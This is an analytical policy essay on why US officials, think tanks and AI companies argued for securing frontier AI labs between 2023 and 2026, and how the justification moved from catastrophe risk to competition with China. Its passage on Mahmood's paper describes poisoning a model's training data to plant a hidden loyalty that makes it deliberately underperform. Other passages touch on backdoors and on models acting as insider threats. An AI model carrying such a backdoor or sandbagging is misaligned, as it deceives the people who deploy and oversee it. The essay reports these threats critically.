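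Biden's memorandum gave these tasks mostly to the government. His staff and the intelligence agencies had 90 days to review whether they gave enough priority to foreign spying on American AI, and 180 days to list the weak points in the AI supply chain. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called theft and espionage a playbook that competitors had used "again and again" and promised that agencies would give AI developers timely warnings about hackers and spies. The memorandum's section on foreign intelligence set no security standard for the labs.

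It also named no country, but in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), one official warned of "strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China", and another said that a classified annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries. Sullivan still wanted talks with China about AI risks, like those the two countries had held in Geneva that May.

The same memorandum still addressed the risk of catastrophe. In it, Biden told the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to try to test at least two leading models before release. The institute would check whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons, or act maliciously on their own. The NSA and the Energy Department would run classified tests. But the memorandum used the risk of catastrophe mainly to argue for testing, and it justified preventing theft by the need to protect the American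 lead in AI. Anthropic's 2023 policy had used the risk of catastrophe to justify both. Sullivan defended safety rules as a way to go faster, comparing them to early railway standards that let trains run at higher speeds.

A month later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further. The first of the 32 recommendations in its annual report was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to the news site MeriTalk. The proposal made reaching AGI before China the goal. It was about building AI rather than securing labs, but theft is a more serious threat to someone who sees AI as a race.

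A freelance journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter objected that the commission had called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Aschenbrenner's chapter gives that objection some support. Although he believed strongly in the race, he thought in 2024 that Chinese leaders probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI and were not yet making their most extreme efforts to steal it. He took this as a reason to hurry.

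### The export rule of January 2025

On January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the first US export controls on model weights. Exporting certain closed weights (those the developer keeps private) would require a licence. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) notes that officials would presume they should refuse a licence. The rule also covered some closed models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Developers could still publish their weights.

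This was close to what Amodei had in mind in 2023 when he described the theft of models as a kind of export. But a licence requirement doesn't stop hackers, who won't apply for a licence. The rule dealt with theft directly in its security standards for storing the weights of advanced closed models, including in data centres abroad.

Officials gave both reasons publicly. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for the world's AI to run "on American rails" and warned that powerful AI in the wrong hands could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), begins by citing a law that treats American technological leadership as a requirement of national security. It then describes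 at more length how AI might help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Judged by the harm they described, the officials who wrote the rule relied more on the catastrophe argument than those who had written about theft in October.

The rule never took effect in practice. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw and replace it. Officials said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The law firm Gibson Dunn had predicted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that the motives behind the rule would carry over to the new administration. That prediction may have been right even though the administration rejected the rule itself.

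### What the dates say about the cause

The shift toward competition with China was already visible in Aschenbrenner's essay in June 2024 and in a presidential memorandum that October. Donald Trump returned to office and DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington in January 2025, so these events could have sped up the shift but not started it.

Aschenbrenner probably did not start it either, at least inside the government. Officials had been working on the memorandum for about a year when Biden signed it, and they consulted companies, allies and members of Congress on the export rule for ten months, starting around March 2024. Both efforts were therefore under way before he published, though officials may not have settled on their reasons that early.

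The election may still have had an effect before the vote, because Trump had a good chance of winning throughout 2024 and people outside government may have chosen arguments that would appeal to either party. This is less likely to explain the memorandum by Biden's own staff, who had little reason to please Trump.

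## How did the reasons read in 2025 and 2026?

In 2025 and 2026 more writers gave competition with China as their main reason for securing AI labs. Either earlier writers had changed their minds or new ones had joined the discussion. Gladstone AI, RAND and Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, published on the subject in 2024 and again later, so comparing their earlier and later work can help show which. All three later gave more weight to rivalry between nations, but only Gladstone put China at the centre of its case.

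### Gladstone AI turns to China

According to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, the State Department commissioned Gladstone's first study in November 2022. Gladstone's staff asked more than 200 people in and around AI which risks worried them. The plan that followed in March 2024 was about the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of human control over AI.

A year later, Harris and Harris (2025), in *America’s Superintelligence Project*, asked how the US government might back a project to build superintelligence and keep China from stealing or crippling it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, toured data centres with former special-forces soldiers and blacked out parts of the public version. They wrote that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. The national-security professionals they interviewed thought this sequence a real possibility:

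1. An American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and steals what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. China sabotages the lab in a way that it can deny.
4. China's leading companies finish the job with the stolen technology.

The Harrises still feared that a superintelligence might be impossible to control, and they argued that failing to control an American one would be far worse than the cost and disruption of their plan. But they also gave control a military purpose. They wanted the project to develop AI tools for blocking rivals, and such tools would be useless if they behaved unpredictably.

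Their attitude to speed changed more sharply. In 2024 Gladstone wanted Congress to ban the largest training runs. In 2025 Harris and Harris wrote of an "imperative for speed" and argued that falling behind China because of burdensome security rules would be as bad as falling behind because of spies. They wanted the government to support, and perhaps subsidise, tools that would make strict security easier for researchers to work with.

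They also described their first study differently in 2025. They introduced it as an investigation of AI's implications for national security, and began with lab insiders telling them that spies regularly stole model weights. Both this description and the earlier one may be fair, since the 200 interviews covered many topics. Putting the thefts first suggests they now expected that finding to matter most to readers.

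The Harrises' evidence for penetration was mostly the judgement of people they did not name. A former defence official with long counterintelligence experience thought China had almost certainly penetrated all the labs severely. The Harrises advised assuming that Beijing knew every algorithmic secret in every American lab, but they had no specific information about which Chinese companies had received them. Their most detailed account came from a former OpenAI researcher, who described two security flaws. One gave users access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights from its servers unnoticed. The researcher said managers knew about both flaws and did not address them for months. If that is right, a thief could have taken the weights, but nobody in the account saw a theft.

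The Harrises began their second study around April 2024 and were warning the press about Chinese theft that June. Their emphasis therefore changed before DeepSeek's breakthrough and Trump's return to office.

### RAND moves from weights to insights

RAND's change is harder to interpret because its researchers changed their subject as well as their emphasis. In 2024 RAND studied model weights and argued for protecting them because they were commercially valuable and their misuse could endanger the public. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights and put competition between great powers first.

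Brass-Gershovich and colleagues began their argument with gains in the efficiency of language models. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. They put the yearly gain at roughly threefold, the rate Aschenbrenner had used in 2024, and warned that theft "could compress years of AI progress for adversaries".

The researchers did not estimate what any particular theft would save. They noted that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks. The efficiency data also stop in 2023, so the rate may have changed since.

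Their best example of a lasting advantage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that stole the method before its inventors published it could have improved every model it built afterwards, though the method alone would not have given it a working model.

They also cited DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several tests although the company reportedly used about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credited this partly to better algorithms, including distillation. The example shows that good methods can make up for a shortage of chips, which is why a rival would want those methods, but it does not show that anyone stole insights from a lab.

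The danger of mass harm came second, but the researchers gave a specific reason for it. Some of the most useful methods apply after the expensive part of training, so they cost little to use. A small team could use them to make a free, openly published model more capable, perhaps enough to help with weapons of mass destruction. Secret methods could therefore be useful to a terrorist as well as to a rival lab. Even so, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called it "highly contested" whether society would gain or lose if general improvements spread, and they took no position on which insights labs should protect.

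Their practical advice did not depend much on who the thief might be. They kept RAND's five classes of attacker and listed 44 ways to obtain insights, including six new ones such as coaxing secrets out of staff, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. At a workshop in May 2025, the 20 experts they consulted worried most about people, especially employees who accidentally reveal secrets at conferences or parties. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

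The researchers then defined five levels of protection for insights, parallel to the levels for weights. The main idea is to divide up knowledge so that no single employee can give away all of it:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- At level 3, the lab sets up formal compartments, with lists of who may enter each one.
- At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, and the lab restricts foreign travel and makes staff take holidays so that irregularities come to light while they are away.
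- At level 5, staff work on the most valuable insights only in isolated buildings, and some may have to live on site.

The experts broadly agreed about the first two levels. At the higher levels, those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential for defending against states.

Only two of the six authors, Nevo and Henry Bradley, had also worked on the 2024 report. The 2024 report came from RAND's Meselson Center, which works to reduce the risk of large-scale catastrophes, and the later one came from its Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which has a broader remit. The changes in authors, centre and asset could explain much of the shift, even if nobody at RAND changed their mind about why labs need protection.

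### Nevo writes for the government

Nevo's own proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published in August 2025, is a better test because he wrote it alone. He wanted to protect "America's strategic AI assets" from theft, tampering and sabotage by the most capable states, but he did not name China.

He argued that America increasingly depended on AI. The value of federal AI contracts had risen almost 1,200% in a year, to $4.6 billion in August 2023. The share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity had grown from 17% to 55% between May 2023 and August 2024. If an enemy had tampered with those systems, relying on them would make the companies less safe.

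Nevo gave two reasons why companies would not spend enough on security on their own. The first, which Aschenbrenner had also given, was that a lab that spent heavily would fall behind American competitors that did not. The second was that a company bears only part of the harm when someone compromises its systems. If a foreign state planted a backdoor in an American model for use in a future war, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime.

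The fear of mass harm appears mainly in his criticism of the labs. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection, which stops professional hackers making a moderate effort, for models that would substantially help someone cause a mass-casualty event. OpenAI had promised no specific measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

RAND's 2024 advice covered only steps that labs could take themselves. In 2025 Nevo asked the White House to lead a two- to three-year programme. Agencies would help labs check their software, screen staff and make hardware harder to tamper with. The NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems every three months by attacking them with the methods of real spies. The government would eventually own data centres built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

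Nevo wanted the country to have the tools ready in case it needed them, but he did not ask labs to adopt them all immediately. He stressed that developing them would not in itself slow AI progress. His essay appeared in a collection of ideas for speeding up AI in science and security, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The collection's readers may have been more receptive to an argument about American assets than to one about disaster.

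### The five questions, before and after

RAND's 2024 report is the starting point for both the 2026 report and Nevo's proposal, so the three comparisons involve five documents.

| Document | Harm feared | Possible thief | What to guard | Who would lose | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, March 2024 | AI as a weapon, and loss of human control | Anyone who might turn AI into a weapon | Powerful models in general | Possibly all of humanity | A ban on the largest training runs, and licences for smaller ones |
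| Harris and Harris, April 2025 | China getting superintelligence first, and loss of control | China above all | Weights, insights, data centres and their supply chain | The United States | Government help, strict vetting and perhaps a national project |
| RAND, May 2024 | Misuse, for example in cyberattacks or biotechnology | Anyone from amateurs to the most capable states | Weights | The company and the wider public | Measures for labs to take |
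| Nevo, August 2025 | Theft or sabotage of AI that the country depends on | Mainly the most capable states, none of them named | Whole AI systems | The US economy and national security | A federal programme to make SL5 possible |
| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | A lost lead, then dangerous abilities in more hands | Anyone from amateurs to the most capable states | Insights | The developer and national security | Measures for labs to choose from |

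Later writers feared sabotage as well as theft, except for Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied only how to keep insights secret. Sabotage has little place in the catastrophe argument, which is about thieves who want to use a model. A terrorist who wants a model's help with a weapon has no reason to damage it, but a state racing America does, because slowing the leader is another way to catch up. The added concern about sabotage is therefore a sign of the competition argument, even where the writer names no country.

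### A RAND report that kept the older reason

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, October 2025) opened with "growing concerns about the societal risks" of advanced AI. Its first examples were Anthropic's admission that it could not rule out a new model helping people make biological weapons, and Google's finding that one of its models was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks.

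In their introduction, the researchers mention China only to warn that strict security rules could slow American developers and give an advantage to foreign competitors, such as those in China, that might not face similar rules. Aschenbrenner had used the same rivalry to argue that every American lab should accept slower progress in return for security. Both points are reasonable, because stronger security preserves the American lead if Chinese labs catch up mainly through theft, but could shrink it if they catch up mostly through their own work.

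Mitch and colleagues compared four governance models, ranging from binding government standards to voluntary cooperation. They advised policymakers to choose based on their own view of how dangerous AI might become. The prospect of catastrophe could justify government-led rules, while a milder view of the risks would favour lighter arrangements. Mitch and colleagues were uncertain how likely a lab's security failure was to cause great harm, because AI had no accidents comparable to those in other regulated industries.

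The researchers did their 17 interviews for this report between January and March 2025, when DeepSeek and the new administration dominated discussion of AI policy, so the report was not a leftover from an earlier period. The people involved also overlapped. Bradley and Wesley Hurd co-wrote both this report and the 2026 one on insights, and Nevo advised on this report's scope. The Meselson Center produced both this report and the 2024 study of weights. RAND researchers could therefore start from danger to society when writing about regulation and from competition when writing about trade secrets, without contradicting themselves.

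### Writers who began with China

Other writers were already making the competition argument when they joined the discussion. Christopher Covino and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote in The Cipher Brief in 2025 about models that labs use internally before releasing them. They argued that these models were the most valuable ones to steal, because they are the most advanced American work, and that China could use stolen ones to strengthen its military and economy. They put the American lead at 7 to 10 months and thought heavy investment and chip controls could preserve or widen it if labs prevented theft and sabotage.

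The Harrises had argued the same year that America had no lead over China until it secured its labs. Both claims can be true if China already has American methods but lacks the chips to make full use of them. In that case, better security would protect only future discoveries.

IAPS still worked on both concerns, that China might steal an unreleased model and that a company might misuse or mishandle it. Its *Scaling Securely* makes recommendations for the executive branch, and the institute has also published a proposed standard for how companies should report the risks of using their unreleased models internally. It designed the standard to satisfy laws in California and New York as well as the European Union's code of practice.

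The political scientist Arnold (2025) combined the reasons in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for War on the Rocks. He listed misaligned AI and malicious users among the dangers and called the possibility that China would develop advanced AGI first "at least as important". He wanted three tiers of regulation. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no regulation. Those in the middle tier would have to disclose their safety tests and keep sensitive assets secret. For the riskiest models, the government would inspect data centres, vet and clear staff, and treat both the models and the methods of building them as state secrets.

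Arnold's tests for assigning models to tiers have more to do with danger than with China. They include whether a model makes decisions autonomously, plans strategically and keeps its goals when someone tries to change them. A model could be very valuable to a Chinese competitor and still score low on those tests, so the strictest security would not apply to it. Arnold may have used China to argue for action and the risk of catastrophe to decide how much action to take.

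He wrote that the Republicans who controlled Congress and the White House were wary of regulation, but that "the national security framing" might win over enough defence-minded lawmakers. He also suggested presenting security spending as a joint investment by government and industry so that it would not look like a regulatory burden. This is direct evidence that at least one writer thought about which reason would persuade Washington. He also gave reasons for thinking the Chinese threat was real, so it doesn't show that he was insincere.

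Mahmood (2026) made the purest version of the competition argument in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, an April 2026 paper for the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials had founded. He described a coordinated Chinese campaign to copy American models by distillation, steal technology, sabotage development and move towards state control of China's own AI industry. His case does not rely on the risk that criminals or terrorists might steal a model.

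His most original warning concerned *model poisoning*, which means corrupting a model by planting material in its training data. Researchers had found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison a model with 13 billion parameters, and that the number needed did not grow with the size of the model. Mahmood feared that Chinese agents could give an American model a hidden loyalty to Beijing. If the Pentagon then used the model to plan operations or design weapons, it might insert flaws or deliberately do badly on tasks that would help America. The experiments make poisoning plausible, but implanting a lasting loyalty that passes every test is much harder than making a model misbehave in response to a particular phrase. Mahmood presented no case of China having poisoned a model this way.

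Mahmood proposed that the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on all American AI developers, including those without military contracts, and that Congress protect employees who report security flaws. Someone who feared catastrophe could support both proposals. He also wanted the NSA to rehearse sabotage attacks on the companies, intelligence agencies to assess how much China gained from each kind of theft, and officials to work with industry on defences against distillation.

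The papers making the case against China had less independent evidence than their number suggests. Arnold relied on the Harrises' 2025 report for his account of how weak the labs' security was. Mahmood took from the same report a joke among researchers that their own company was the leading Chinese AI lab, and quoted Aschenbrenner on how freely secrets circulated at parties. The Harrises had also drawn on Aschenbrenner's essay. Arnold and Mahmood both cited the prosecution of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, and Mahmood treated it as proof that China was running espionage operations against American AI companies. Four months later, the judge threw out the espionage convictions.

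### Counting words in policy documents

A handful of papers may not represent the wider debate, and a computer can compare far more text. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) used a computer to study official AI policy documents from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They examined whether governments mean the same things by shared words such as "safety".

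Their program moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then gave each pair a score between −1 and 1:

score = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows containing the term x, and P(x,y) is the share containing both x and y. Two terms score 0 if they appear together only as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they always appear together. The researchers discarded pairs with negative scores, linked most of the rest into a network for each government, and looked at which terms had the most connections.

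In the European documents, "safety" was most closely tied to "health" (a score of 0.52). In the American ones it was tied to "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was tied to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang concluded that the three governments regulate different things under the name "safety", with Europe certifying AI as a product, America trying to make it work reliably in each industry, and China managing it as part of keeping social order.

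The American result looks fragile because it seems to rest on a single use each of "robustness" and "reliability". Each word appeared in exactly 15 American windows, which is how many would contain a single use if the window moves one term at a time. The European result is sturdier, because "health" appeared in 975 windows, 715 of which also contained "safety".

Guo and Zhang pooled three years of documents, so their study could not show whether the reasons for securing labs in 2025 differed from those in 2023. They also left out the companies and think tanks that made most of the proposals. Their list of about 50 leading American terms includes "automated system" (209 uses), "discrimination" (49) and "security" (25), but not "China", "theft" or "weights". That suggests the collection was weighted towards the everyday harms of automated decisions. The missing terms do not show that American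 officials were unconcerned about theft, since Biden's memorandum of October 2024 dealt at length with foreign spying on AI.

A better count, separated by year and including the think tanks, could show whether writers mentioned China more often, but not why. A search for "China" would find nothing in Nevo's plan for keeping out the most capable state hackers, but it would find the word in the introduction by Mitch and colleagues, who mentioned China to argue against making security rules too strict.

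## Did the new administration change the argument, or did advocates adapt to it?

President Trump's return to office in January 2025 changed the stated purpose of American AI policy. Officials' reason for protecting AI labs changed much less, because Biden's officials had already cited the American lead in October 2024. Companies and advocates did adapt. In March 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote to the White House using the new administration's vocabulary, and OpenAI cited competition with China to ask for much more than security. It is harder to tell whether any of them changed their views as well as their wording.

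### What officials changed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, his first day back in office, by signing Executive Order 14148, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The revocation ended the earlier order's reporting rule for labs.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He declared a policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. He named no rival country and did not mention theft. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, undo anything that conflicted with the new policy, and write an action plan within 180 days.

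Vice President JD Vance took the same position on February 11 at a summit in Paris that followed the 2023 safety summit in Britain. He told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity and said, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," according to GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025). The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) describes the speech as a warning that too much regulation could cripple a growing industry.

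Vance did bring up theft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes him as saying that some authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies, spy services and surveillance. He did not say which regimes.

In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Biden had asked the institute to test leading models before their release. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", a criticism of his predecessors. Critics soon accused the administration and the companies of using security as a pretext for deregulation.

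Much of the institute's work continued after the name change. Its staff would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick gave them new duties that fit the competition argument. They would compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for back doors in foreign models and track "the state of international AI competition".

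Biden had also wanted the institute to check whether American models might act maliciously on their own. Lutnick's examples of "demonstrable risks" did not include this, and he mentioned covert malicious behaviour only when discussing adversaries' systems.

Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, described the name change as a shift from reducing long-term risk to speed and global competitiveness. The list of duties supports that reading, except that testing for weapons risks remained a central task.

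### Why the Action Plan wanted labs protected

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. In the introduction, Trump's senior advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and had to win it as it had won the space race.

The plan sets out three principles that apply throughout. The first two concern American workers and freedom from ideological bias, and the third is to keep advanced technology "from being misused or stolen by malicious actors". People worried about terrorists could support that wording as easily as people worried about China.

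The plan covers labs more specifically under the heading "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies). The stated reason is "maintaining American leadership in AI", which the plan says requires the government to balance the spread of new technology against national security and to deal with threats to "American AI companies, talent, intellectual property, and systems".

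The advisers' one recommendation is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies work with leading developers so that companies can defend themselves against hackers, insiders and others. The advisers set no standard, deadline or budget.

This is the competition argument in that the harm feared is the loss of American leadership. But the advisers did not name China in that passage, although elsewhere in the plan they wrote about Chinese censorship, Chinese influence on international standards and the growth of China's electricity grid.

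Their reason is nearly the same as the one Biden's officials gave in the October 2024 memorandum. The larger difference is that by July 2025 the Trump administration had dropped Biden's reporting rule and announced the end of his export rule, including its security standards for storing weights.

The plan's strictest security language concerns the government's own computers. Trump's advisers expected agencies to run AI on some of their most sensitive data, so they wanted data centres for the military and spy agencies that could resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". That is close to RAND's definition of SL5. They asked officials to write technical standards for these data centres with help from industry, but did not propose applying them to the companies' own sites.

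The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank that had set up a task force on SL5, welcomed the plan but objected to this gap. It said private labs needed the same protection because most could not keep out the most capable states. It also gave a reason unrelated to China, that the models themselves might act as insider threats.

Trump's advisers also kept the government's tests for dangerous abilities but justified them differently. They reasoned that because America led in AI, the risks in American models were probably a preview of what foreign adversaries would soon have. On that view, testing whether an American model can help with weapons is partly a way to find out what rivals will be able to do.

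### Three letters to the White House

Before writing its AI Action Plan, the administration asked the public for advice. NITRD (2025), the federal coordinating office that collected the comments, described the purpose as finding actions "to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep burdensome requirements from holding companies back. Commenters were therefore answering a question about how to stay ahead. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports more than 10,000 comments, so the letters from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are a tiny sample, and they come from companies with an unusual amount to protect.

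All three companies repeated the word "dominance". OpenAI put Trump's sentence about it at the top of its letter, Google welcomed the goal, and Anthropic offered to help "maintain and strengthen" it. They used the idea in very different ways.

| Company | How it used China | What it asked for on lab security | What else it asked for in the name of leadership or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | As the main rival, in about 30 references to the country, its government or its ruling party | Classified warnings about threats, faster clearances, and security conditions for data centres abroad | Relief from state laws, freedom to train on copyrighted works, money and permits for building |
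| Anthropic | As the target of chip controls and a builder of AI with military uses | Eight measures, including federal security standards and shared intelligence | Tighter chip controls, 50 gigawatts of new power, more use of AI by federal agencies |
| Google | Only in a passage about patents | Shared warnings about threats, joint research and voluntary standards | A federal override of state laws on frontier models, copyright exceptions, lighter export rules |

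Anthropic (2025) wrote the most about security and gave the most developed reason for it. The United States had denied advanced chips to certain countries, but models are trained on such chips, so a country that stole a model would get the benefit of the computing power without owning the hardware. Anthropic concluded that a single successful theft "could significantly harm the entire export control regime". Amodei had made a less developed version of this argument in 2023, when he described model theft as a kind of export.

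The passage does not name China, but readers in Washington would have understood the reference, because the same letter includes a request for tighter controls on a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

The company's eight requests were mostly for government help. It wanted secure channels between labs and the intelligence agencies, joint monitoring of adversaries' AI with allied spy services, and faster security clearances. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write new security standards for the computers that train and run models, and standards for hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs. It also suggested that agencies make better security a condition of buying AI.

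Anthropic's July 2023 proposal, which mentioned no country, had already included conditions on government purchases and sharing of threat information. Those two measures stayed the same while the justification for them came to focus more on American interests. Two-party control, the proposal's main recommendation, was not among the eight later measures, perhaps because the White House had asked what government should do.

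Anthropic also kept the catastrophe argument. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. The company asked Trump to preserve the AI Safety Institute and said that if evidence showed critical risks to national security, the law should require developers to test for them. One of its eight security requests was a study of how to keep control of highly autonomous models.

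OpenAI (2025) made China the subject of its whole letter. Its vice president for global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. He asked for much less on lab security than Anthropic did. He wanted the government to give companies classified intelligence about threats, including "economic espionage by China", and to speed up the clearances that let a company's sites handle secret work. For data centres in allied countries, OpenAI suggested requirements to protect model weights and screen staff, and a ban on Chinese equipment. It proposed no new security requirements for its own sites in America, and it was lukewarm about export controls on weights, referring to controls "if any".

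Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) shows that a company could use the language of competition while barely mentioning China. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" but mentioned China only to point out that Chinese holders were receiving many more American patents, some of which might block American companies. On security, it asked for more sharing of threat information, joint research into protecting data centres and chips, and voluntary NIST guidelines for the most capable models. It also said policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI.

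Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted that the companies also disagreed about how to counter China. Their positions tended to follow their businesses. Google, which rents out computers around the world, said Biden's export rule overburdened American cloud providers. OpenAI, which wanted customers abroad, asked for more countries to get the easiest treatment under the rule. Anthropic wanted a tighter rule that let fewer chips through without review. IBM wanted the State Department to focus on restricting "hardware, not AI model weights", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025).

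### What the race was used to justify

OpenAI's two most valuable requests had little to do with theft. One was federal protection from state AI laws. OpenAI had counted 781 AI bills in the states that year. It argued that states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so every state rule gives China a small advantage. In return for protection, companies would voluntarily cooperate with the federal government.

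OpenAI's one example of a law it wanted to escape was California's SB 1047, which it described as a regulation on "frontier model security". Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the bill in 2024. Among other things, it would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against theft, including by sophisticated attackers. Someone who mainly feared Chinese spies might have wanted to keep that requirement. OpenAI could argue that a single federal arrangement with access to secret intelligence would protect weights better than fifty sets of state rules. But the arrangement it proposed was optional, so a lab with weak security could have stayed out.

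OpenAI's other request was for the government to defend training AI models on copyrighted works without permission as fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Many authors and publishers object to the practice. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would use the same works whatever the law said, and that if American companies could not, "the race for AI is effectively over". It did not estimate how much worse its models would be without the disputed works, or what it would cost to pay for them. Without some such figure, readers cannot tell whether requiring permission would make America lose the race or only raise OpenAI's expenses.

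In October 2025 OpenAI again cited competition with China, this time to argue for more electricity. It told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 (OpenAI, 2025). Those figures are relevant because the race depends on data centres. But OpenAI has used the same argument for electricity, copyright, state laws and security, so using it for security does not show that the company cares about security in particular.

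Google also asked for a federal override of state laws on frontier models and for copyright exceptions, but on the grounds of innovation and a unified national framework. It cited security when it urged the government to oppose requirements to publish information that could show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Anthropic, by contrast, said in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that securing American leadership still required transparency standards and strict export controls, though much of the plan reflected the company's March letter.

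Officials gave the companies part of what they wanted on state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that without the ban America would lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact it. In the July plan, Trump's advisers proposed steering federal AI money away from states with rules they considered burdensome. Trump returned to the subject in December in another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he claimed to have ended his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry".

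OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as part of a single "front door" to the federal government for AI companies. Three months later, the Commerce Department described the renamed institute as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. The similarity and the timing suggest that officials listened to OpenAI, but the administration already wanted fewer rules and could have reached the same idea on its own.

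### Is there direct evidence of a strategy?

The lobbying explanation is that advocates chose the competition argument because they thought it would persuade the people in power. The best proof would be a memo or a witness showing that they did. American lobbying disclosures rarely help, because companies must report how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not how they chose their arguments.

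Arnold's 2025 article in War on the Rocks comes closest to showing that advocates adapted their argument, because he wrote openly that a national-security framing might win over Republicans who disliked regulation. An older example is Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing, which Abiri cites. They show him preparing the China argument as a defence against regulation. If a senator suggested breaking up Facebook, he could answer that American technology companies were a key asset for the country and that a break-up would strengthen Chinese ones. But the notes concern a different company and a different threat, seven years earlier, and someone can rehearse an argument and also believe it.

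The comments on the Action Plan show a milder adaptation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, used Trump's goal to argue for nearly the opposite of his policy. In its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), the group first agreed with the White House that the right policies could "solidify" America's position as the leader in AI, then said the country was not on that path because AI systems were "fundamentally insecure and unreliable".

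The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, said in its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) that its advice would help "deny advantages to adversaries". The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which the leading labs support, instead introduced itself by describing its work on the most serious risks to national security and public safety. Respondents to the request for comments did not have to begin with the race against China.

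Other evidence is only about timing. On February 4, 2025, two weeks after Trump took office, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons and published a post saying that democracies should lead in AI. Abiri treats this as part of an industry-wide move towards national security. The timing is consistent with an attempt to please the new administration, but also with a decision Google had been considering for months.

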